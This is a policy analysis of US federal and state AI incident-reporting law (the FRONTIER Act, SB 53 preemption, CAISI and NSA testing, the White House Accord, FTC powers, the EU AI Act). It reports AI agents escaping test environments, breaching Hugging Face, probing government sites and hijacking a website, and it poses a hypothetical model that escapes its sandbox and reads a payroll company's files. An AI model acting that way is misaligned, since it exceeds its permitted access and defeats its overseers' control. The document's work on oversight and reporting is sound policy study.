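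This wording would have changed which state reports were easiest to defend. California's best argument under the 2025 moratorium was for reports on models that never left the company. Under the June draft, its best argument would have been for reports on models already on sale, because an incident six months after release is not obviously part of development. The duties about unreleased models would have been the first to be preempted.

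The federal reporting duties would also have lapsed three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. CAISI would have had 180 days to open its reporting channel, which would have left about two and a half years of federal reports. Once the duties lapsed, states that had not repealed their laws could have enforced them again.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, the same six members introduced the frontier safety parts of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

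The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would redirect incident reports to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. Every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, would have to report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Under Secretary could require further information by regulation, which Cal OES cannot do. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger would still send reports to law enforcement, and it would still be unclear whether the company must also file an ordinary report.

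The definition of an incident returns to California's four categories, but it no longer requires death or injury for loss of control or unauthorized access to weights, which is a large change. The other two categories, harm from a materialized catastrophic risk and deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, are much the same as California's. The definition drops the June draft's category for failed safeguards, which avoids many trivial reports but also removes a useful backstop. Neither federal text defines loss of control.

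The bill also covers internal use, which the draft omitted. Large frontier developers would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts. Attorneys general who opt in would also receive these summaries, so more officials could see them than under the state laws.

Under H.R. 9925, a company is a large developer if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover some companies that spend heavily but fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. A company that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would still be exempt from the heavier duties. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds, and the computing threshold for frontier models, but could not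 lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

Three other provisions would tell federal officials more than any state now learns:

- A developer that redacts a document it publishes would have to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. California only makes the company keep one.
- Large developers would need an annual outside audit of whether they follow their frameworks, much as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would also need a licensed organization to assess, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate.
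- The licensed organization would send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then order the company to suspend development, release or internal use of the model. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order with a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison. No state official has a comparable power under the frontier laws. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

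Gaps in the bill's confidentiality protections could affect what companies are willing to write. The bill exempts the licensed organizations' assessments from the Freedom of Information Act but does not exempt incident reports or internal-use summaries. The Act's existing exemption for confidential business information would probably protect much of their content. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to restrict access but sets no confidentiality rule for the state attorneys general who receive copies.

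Attorneys general might not receive those copies, because they would opt in "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. The bill sets deadlines for three other sets of regulations but none for this one, so an Under Secretary who did not want to share reports could delay indefinitely. An attorney general could argue in court that the right exists without a regulation, but would receive no copies while the case continued.

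#### The state duties it would bar

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. This is ceiling preemption, but it covers less than the June draft did. AB 2013's training-data summaries would probably survive because their purpose is not to manage catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they cover reports by employees rather than disclosures by companies. The savings clause preserves generally applicable laws, such as those California is using to sue OpenAI, and rules on AI use, child protection and state purchasing.

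Only the June draft has the three-year limit. H.R. 9925 has no expiry date for either the federal duties or the bar on state law.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean duties that states impose after the bill becomes law, in which case SB 53 would stay in force but California could not strengthen it. It could also mean duties beyond the federal ones, in which case all three state laws would be preempted. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the second reading, saying the clause is "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A judge might give little weight to a summary from one member's office, but the ban on enforcing as well as adopting state laws also supports that reading. Either reading would block the 48-hour reporting deadline that Newsom's officials recommended in November.

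If the bill did override the existing state laws, it would do so before federal reporting was in place. Section 9 has no delayed start, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to open a channel for incident reports, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. For up to six months, no public body would have a working right to incident reports from frontier developers. The gap could last longer, because the Commerce Department has a poor record with such deadlines. Its list of onerous state laws, for example, is overdue. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

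The bar on state incident reporting is also wider than the federal duty that would replace it. Federal reports would cover only frontier models, while the bar covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without any computing threshold. If a thief copied the weights of a company's specialized biology model trained with far less than 10^26 operations, no federal rule would require a report, and on the natural reading a state could not require one either. The drafters could fix this by inserting the word "frontier."

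### Trahan's November version

According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. Developers would have to report more incidents and would face disclosure duties and audits covering recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors with little human direction.

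California officials recommended a similar disclosure rule in November, but no state has enacted one. If Trahan's version passed before any state's, federal officials would be the first in the country with a right to the information.

Switching to floor preemption would help states less at first than it might seem. The three state laws' incident rules are weaker than the July bill's because they cover loss of control only when someone is hurt. If Trahan kept a definition at least as broad as the July bill's, a court might hold that SB 53's incident rule was preempted. Cal OES would then lose its incident reports until the Legislature widened the definition, which it could not do under the July bill.

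Courts would also have difficulty deciding which law is stricter. Suppose California adopted a 48-hour deadline but kept its injury requirement, while federal law required a report within 72 hours whether or not anyone was hurt. California's law would be stricter on timing but narrower in scope. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they would have to choose one. If they compared each provision separately, a developer would report injuries to Cal OES within 48 hours and every loss of control to the Under Secretary within 72. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that a state may always require a copy of the report.

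### One breach under each set of rules

The table compares California's law with the two federal texts from June and July.

| | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Every frontier developer | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue | Every frontier developer |
| Recipient | Cal OES | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
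| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Loss of control without injury | Not reportable under that category | Reportable | Reportable |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | A channel, with no express duty to use it | Every three months, or a schedule the Under Secretary accepts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
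| Copies for state attorneys general | At the discretion of state officials | On opting in | On opting in, once regulations exist |
| State laws displaced | None | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date |

Suppose a large developer in California is testing an unreleased model. On March 1 the model escapes its test environment, gets into a payroll company's systems and reads files. Nobody is hurt. On March 5 the payroll company sends the developer logs of the intrusion, and on March 10 the developer confirms that its model was responsible.

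Under SB 53 the developer would probably report nothing. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The damage is also far below $1 billion, and nobody accessed the model's weights. A report would be due only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face breach, which was larger, did not meet the threshold. If the developer had assessed the danger of using the model internally, Cal OES might read about it in the next quarterly summary.

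Under the June draft, the developer would have to report to CAISI by March 25 at the latest, or by March 20 if the day the logs arrived counts as the discovery date. The escape would count as a failure of risk mitigation and probably also as loss of control. CAISI could order an extra audit, but the draft's reporting and audit sections don't authorize it to stop the tests.

The July bill would require a report by March 8, assuming the logs were enough for a reasonable belief. The developer has one argument against reporting that the June draft would not have allowed, which is that its engineers could shut the model down at any moment and so never lost control. That seems a poor argument when the engineers did not know where the model was, but the bill does not define loss of control, and the company makes the first decision about whether it occurred. After a report, the Under Secretary could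 order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment. An emergency order is less likely because the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

Trahan's November version would also cover the escape, unless it drops part of the July definition. California could then also require a report to Cal OES with a shorter deadline, as its officials want.

Neither SB 53 nor the June and July texts would require the developer to warn the payroll company. In this example the payroll company noticed the intrusion on its own, as Hugging Face did in July. A victim with poorer security might learn of an intrusion only if an official who had read the report decided to tell it.

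### The case for a federal recipient

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, makes the most developed case for moving this work to the federal government. He thinks AI could have extremely serious national security consequences within ten years and perhaps within two. If it does, he argues, governments will need to regulate it seriously, and only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional role to do that. Because an agency cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months during a crisis, he thinks Congress should start building it now, even if the first rules only reproduce what states already require.

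Bullock's other argument, about rulemaking, is that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms, and California cannot make xAI write a better one. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for such documents, and the July bill would require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements within 180 days.

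He applies the same reasoning to audits. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors and has no express power to write detailed rules for them, so he expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. A federal office that licensed auditors and could revoke their licenses would give them a reason to be strict. His argument is persuasive about Illinois, but the federal system would not remove the pressure entirely, since developers would still choose which licensed auditor to hire.

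Federal officials could also read reports alongside classified intelligence. If a developer reported that someone had copied its model's weights, an intelligence agency might already be following the group responsible, and a Cal OES analyst would seldom know. The June draft would have required CAISI to consult the intelligence community on its evaluations. But the July bill does not expressly direct the Under Secretary to share incident reports with any other federal agency, and it restricts access to personnel with a specific need to know. A sharing clause like New York's would make this argument for federal reporting much stronger.

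The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. This argument is weaker for reporting than for audits. A company can send one report to several offices, but fifty states with separate auditing rules could each demand access to the same confidential material.

These benefits depend on the Commerce Department doing the work. Bullock acknowledges that Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Under the July bill, Lutnick would appoint the Under Secretary. The bill also omits the $100 million a year in the June draft, and its only dedicated funding is a fee that covers the cost of registering large developers. Bullock responds that a more willing official could still use the law later. That is true, but under the July bill the states would also have to wait for that official.

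### What states would give up

Bullock called the June draft by far the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had publicly introduced. But he concluded that it would do more harm than good if Congress enacted it unchanged, because its preemption clause was too broad.

He expected courts to judge a state law by what it does rather than how it is labeled, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down California's slaughterhouse rules in *National Meat*. On that test, the draft would almost certainly displace AB 2013, a Texas law that prohibits developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and the law that replaced Colorado's AI Act. It might also displace state rules on chatbots for children, if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. Bullock thought it made no political sense for a bill to override child safety laws without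 offering child safety rules in return.

He worried more about laws that states have not yet written. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has, and he expected worsening risks to make stronger state laws possible between 2027 and 2029. A three-year bar would block those laws and might leave the country with a framework designed for the models of 2026. He also criticized the draft's whistleblower section, which protected employees who report violations of federal law but not those who report grave dangers that violate no federal law.

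The July bill answers part of Bullock's criticism of the draft. He had said that replacing state transparency, audit and incident-reporting laws with strong federal versions would be "a very reasonable compromise", and Section 9 comes close to that. But the bill drops the whistleblower section. Its bar on state law also has no end date, which makes his worry about an outdated framework more serious. The wider bar on incident reporting makes the exchange unequal too, because it covers models that the federal duties do not.

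The 203 state legislators who opposed the draft in June, including Utah's Doug Fiefia, raised the same concern about time, objecting to its three-year freeze on state AI laws. The July bill froze a smaller area but had no time limit. Newsom's November proposals to widen SB 53 would also achieve little if Congress barred California from enacting them.

On the July text alone, and assuming the Commerce Department did its job, government would learn more about an incident like the Hugging Face breach than it would from all three state laws together. The report would arrive sooner, would not require an injury, and could be requested by attorneys general across the country. But states would lose the ability to correct the rule when it failed. That ability matters because the first year of SB 53 exposed a flaw in its definition that legislators had not addressed, and the federal definition also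 has an undefined term at its center. Trahan's floor would preserve the ability, though it would produce some duplicate reports. Starting preemption only when the federal channel opened would close the six-month gap with almost no drawback.

### After the November elections

LegiScan's record from September shows H.R. 9925 in two House committees, with no action since its introduction. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues.

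With those numbers, Democrats could pass Trahan's version in the House without Obernolte. In the Senate they would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. They would also need President Trump's signature, because they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would preempt state laws, and a bill that lets California and New York go further does little to meet that request. Obernolte's support therefore matters beyond his own vote, because he could help bring Senate Republicans and the White House along, though he could also hold out for a ceiling.

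Supporters of preemption could try to attach it to the annual defense bill again this winter, as they did in 2025. For the current bill, Lau and colleagues describe a push over exports of AI chips to China, which House leaders of both parties want to restrict. A clause preempting state AI laws would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to provide them weeks before they take control of both chambers.

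The elections also changed who would receive copies under an opt-in. Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Iowa's attorney general led the 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI in August, so interest in the subject there did not depend on party. Under the July bill, each of the five new attorneys general could read federal incident reports and sue over violations, unless the US Attorney General sued first.

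In the meantime, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Its members would call contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find out what happened and advise Congress. They may learn a good deal that way, but companies can decline to talk to them.

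## What federal and European authorities can learn without state laws

If courts or Congress voided the California, New York and Illinois laws and no federal statute replaced them, no American official would have a standing right to a report about a frontier model. The federal government would still learn something from companies that agreed to government testing, and it could investigate once an incident became public. The European Commission would still receive regular reports, because US preemption does not affect European law.

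### Testing before release

CAISI's agreements with developers are the main regular source of information. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed in 2024, renegotiated theirs. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often remove or reduce a model's safeguards before the tests, so evaluators can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities.

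These tests show officials what models can do, mainly in hacking, biology and chemistry. They are much less useful for learning about incidents. CAISI's announcement mentions information-sharing but no duty to report that a model has escaped or that someone has stolen its weights. An agreement could contain such a duty, but the company would have accepted it voluntarily.

If a company withdrew, CAISI could not fine it or delay its next release. CAISI could still test the company's models after their public release, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, but probably only with the safeguards switched on, and it would learn nothing about unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted every major US frontier lab as a participant, although Meta was not among the five participants. It also pointed out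 that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a Commerce Secretary could end the program.

The National Security Agency (NSA) runs a newer scheme that covers only hacking ability. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a June executive order, created it. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The scheme would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, so the period would have no start date if a company kept a model for its own staff.

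The White House finished the details of its AI testing framework by early August and has kept them confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say his company had submitted its Astra model.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) notes that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while the government has kept its test methods classified. She thinks officials could do the same for AI. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House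 maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is less troubled, arguing that no test can certify a model as safe and that the real benefit is the government's head start on new cyber capabilities.

The NSA can learn as much from a secret test as from a public one. But secrecy keeps the results from Congress and the states, and outsiders may not notice if a developer stops taking part.

The more a company fears the government, the less voluntary the scheme is. Two weeks after the June export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats this as evidence that the controls had worked as a threat. The controls shut Anthropic's models down for nineteen days, by De Mooy's count, so a company that wants to sell a model has good reason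 to cooperate. The threat is much weaker for a model the company never plans to sell, because officials have no launch to hold up.

A testing agreement did not prevent the episode with Anthropic either. The company had worked with CAISI since 2024, yet Bullock writes that the government was apparently caught by surprise in June and had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes. Officials may have been reacting to a vulnerability that nobody had found before release, but access to a model still did not give them a reliable warning of the problem that worried them most.

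Federal contracts and testing by Britain's AI Security Institute can add to this picture, but companies enter both by agreement.

### What the White House Accord gives the government

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four commitments:

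1. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and make sure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal team and the external auditor.

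The auditor would report its findings to the board committee but not to the government, and the signatories did not promise to publish them. Illinois's law, by contrast, requires the company to publish a redacted copy of its audit and send it to two state offices. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor and sets no common testing method.

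The Accord covers a broad range of subjects. It applies to models during training, when most of the states' publication duties do not yet apply, and it addresses the kind of unauthorized access that California's definition of an incident did not cover in July. If the companies keep their promises, their directors will receive much of the information a regulator would want.

Officials could still get some of this information indirectly. A board committee's reports are specific documents, so an investigator would know what to demand. A company that publicly promised outside audits and then skipped them might be deceiving its customers, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue under its existing powers. The signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to codify the steps "into laws or regulations", but until then no official can require a company to keep its commitments merely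 because it signed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force will contact AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group's other leaders are FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

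El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no stated authority, oversight duties or role in enforcing the Accord for the group. A developer could therefore decline to answer its questions. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes the group's job as coordinating the federal response, not regulating companies.

According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters, the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to the White House, or until about February 1, 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Its most relevant task is a review expected to examine how companies and agencies now report AI breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. The review could lead to a reporting duty, but the Force receives only what companies and agencies choose to give it.

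### Inquiries by the FTC

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Unlike Clayton's group, the FTC can compel answers. In an ordinary investigation it issues civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas and must concern a possible violation of law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to file written reports even if it suspects no violation. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions.

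Section 6(b) covers "annual or special" reports, so the FTC could use it to collect information every year. In the 1970s the FTC required hundreds of large manufacturers to file yearly financial data by line of business, and a federal appeals court upheld the program. Based on that precedent, the FTC could order the handful of frontier developers to file a yearly report describing every loss of control, including those involving unreleased models. A company that refused would face a court order and daily penalties.

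This is probably the most underrated power the federal government would have left. Its main limits are the FTC's purpose and leadership. The FTC protects consumers and competition, and a developer could argue that a model's escape from an internal test concerns neither. Under Ferguson, the agency has been withdrawing from cases that might burden AI companies. It also has to protect trade secrets, though it can share confidential files with other law enforcement agencies that agree to protect them.

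The FTC's powers to act on a report are narrower than those in the July federal bill. The FTC could sue a company that had misled customers about safety or treated them unfairly, but it could not suspend a model simply because the model was dangerous.

### Congressional inquiries

Congress can investigate more subjects than the FTC, because a committee can look into almost anything on which it might legislate. It can also publish what it finds. But a letter from individual members, such as the one several senators sent the administration about the NSA scheme, cannot compel a response. That takes a subpoena from a committee or its chair, so the majority party normally controls whether one is issued.

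Republicans hold that power until January. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. From January, Democrats will run the committees, and their agenda includes how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. Senator Ed Markey joked that Congress would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. It is less clear who will send them, because Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

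A subpoena could obtain records of the incidents that Bonta's office says OpenAI left out of its public reports. But it would be a single demand for documents that already exist, and a company could fight it for months. House subpoenas also lapse when each two-year Congress ends. To keep Congress regularly informed, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that De Mooy describes, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it received a report of a serious incident. Unless another statute or order required such reports, the department would depend on people submitting them voluntarily.

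### The agents that probed government sites

In late September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites. The Associated Press reported that the incidents happened in the summer and that OpenAI paused training of its latest models within hours of the disclosure. Because the sites belonged to the federal government, the episode is a good test of how well it can learn about such events on its own.

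The agencies learned of the activity no later than the public did, but it is unclear whether they had already noticed it in their logs or heard about it privately from OpenAI. Federal agencies monitor their networks and report intrusions to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so they may well have recorded the traffic. But strangers scan public websites all the time, and a log entry might show an unfamiliar address trying a few pages without showing that an AI agent had sent the requests or that its developer had not meant it to.

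OpenAI was best placed to make that connection, but no federal rule written for AI developers required it to tell anyone. A CAISI evaluation could have shown that the model was good at hacking, but not that it had visited a particular site. California's law probably did not require a report either, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

Two parts of the June executive order are related to the problem. One told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with volunteer companies to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities. A developer could tell the clearinghouse in advance about scans it had planned, but not about an agent that went beyond its assigned task. The other told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors can subpoena records through a grand jury, but the main computer-crime statute generally requires intent, which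 is hard to show when nobody told the agent to break in.

After OpenAI's disclosure, the FTC, Congress and prosecutors all had reason to ask questions. A duty like the one in the July bill might have led to a report within 72 hours, if OpenAI itself knew of the probing and the probing counted as loss of control.

### Could the Defense Production Act support a new reporting order?

The President could probably order AI developers to report to the federal government, if section 705 of the Defense Production Act is in force when he signs the order. President Biden's 2023 order relied on that section, which is temporary. Congress last set a long-term expiry date in 2018, for September 30, 2025, so any new order depends on the extensions that Congress has passed since.

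No court has ruled on whether section 705 covers the training of general-purpose models. A developer could argue that Congress meant the section for studying industrial capacity, including shortages of machine parts, not for continuously supervising one industry. The government would answer that the military now relies on these models and that foreign intelligence services want to steal them. The government's argument has become easier to make since 2024, as the models have become better at hacking.

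Trump's June order would not prevent a new survey, because its disclaimer of mandatory licensing does not mention reporting. Clayton's group is expected to consider how the government could use existing powers, and section 705 is the closest fit. But Trump revoked the last order for such a survey and has ruled out federal AI regulation, so a new one during his term looks unlikely.

A later president could get a new survey out quickly, since the first went out about three months after Biden signed his order. The new survey could add questions about loss-of-control incidents. Answers would be compulsory and would arrive before anything had gone wrong. Neither CAISI's tests nor the Accord meets both conditions. The order would last only as long as the President wanted it.

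### What developers must tell the European Commission

Developers that sell in the European Union already have most of the duties that Washington does not impose. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a large training run before it ends.

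Developers of these models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, even indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
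- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough, and no billion-dollar threshold applies to property. Like California's definition, however, it depends largely on harm that has already happened.

A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets the deadlines. A company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. While the problem continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. American state laws require only one short report, with no follow-up.

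Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined and has to show that it complies in some other way. Signatories give the AI Office unredacted copies of their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model's risks, normally by the time the model goes on the market. On paper, the AI Office therefore receives more information about American models than California does, since California has no right to see an unredacted framework without a subpoena.

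The main gap is unreleased models, because the Act excludes most research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Arnold and Llerena write that the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 was already on sale, so OpenAI could not easily claim that the whole event fell outside the Act. That claim would have been much stronger if only the unreleased model had been involved.

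#### Powers since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not penalize companies that ignored them. When OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, the company may have owed the AI Office a report, depending on how serious the harm was, but the Commission could not have fined it for not reporting.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to send a company binding requests for any information necessary to assess whether it complies with the Act, even if there has been no incident. This could include internal logs or the reasoning behind a decision not to report. The Commission must state the purpose of a request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the possible fine. The AI Office may begin with informal talks, so a binding request will often follow months of contact.

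If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it, either itself or through outside experts. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's law. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

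A company could avoid these duties by keeping a model out of Europe, at the cost of a very large market.

#### From Brussels to Washington

Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with another country's government only if the Commission or member states have a confidentiality agreement with that country. In July they wrote that the United States and its allies had yet to invest in a shared system. An agreement would permit sharing but not require it, so Washington could not count on receiving any particular report.

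Another difficulty is that the Act refers to the "regulatory authorities" of other countries, and CAISI might not qualify because it tests models and writes guidance but does not regulate anyone. The FTC or the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would be more likely to qualify. California would probably have no route of its own to the information, because Cal OES is a state agency and is not a regulator either.

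Federal authorities could get the same documents more simply from the companies themselves. The Act's confidentiality rules bind the authorities that receive the reports but do not stop a company from giving its own copy to someone else. OpenAI could send CAISI whatever it files in Brussels with almost no extra work. If it refused, a congressional committee or the FTC could demand the copies, using the European deadlines to work out roughly which reports should exist.
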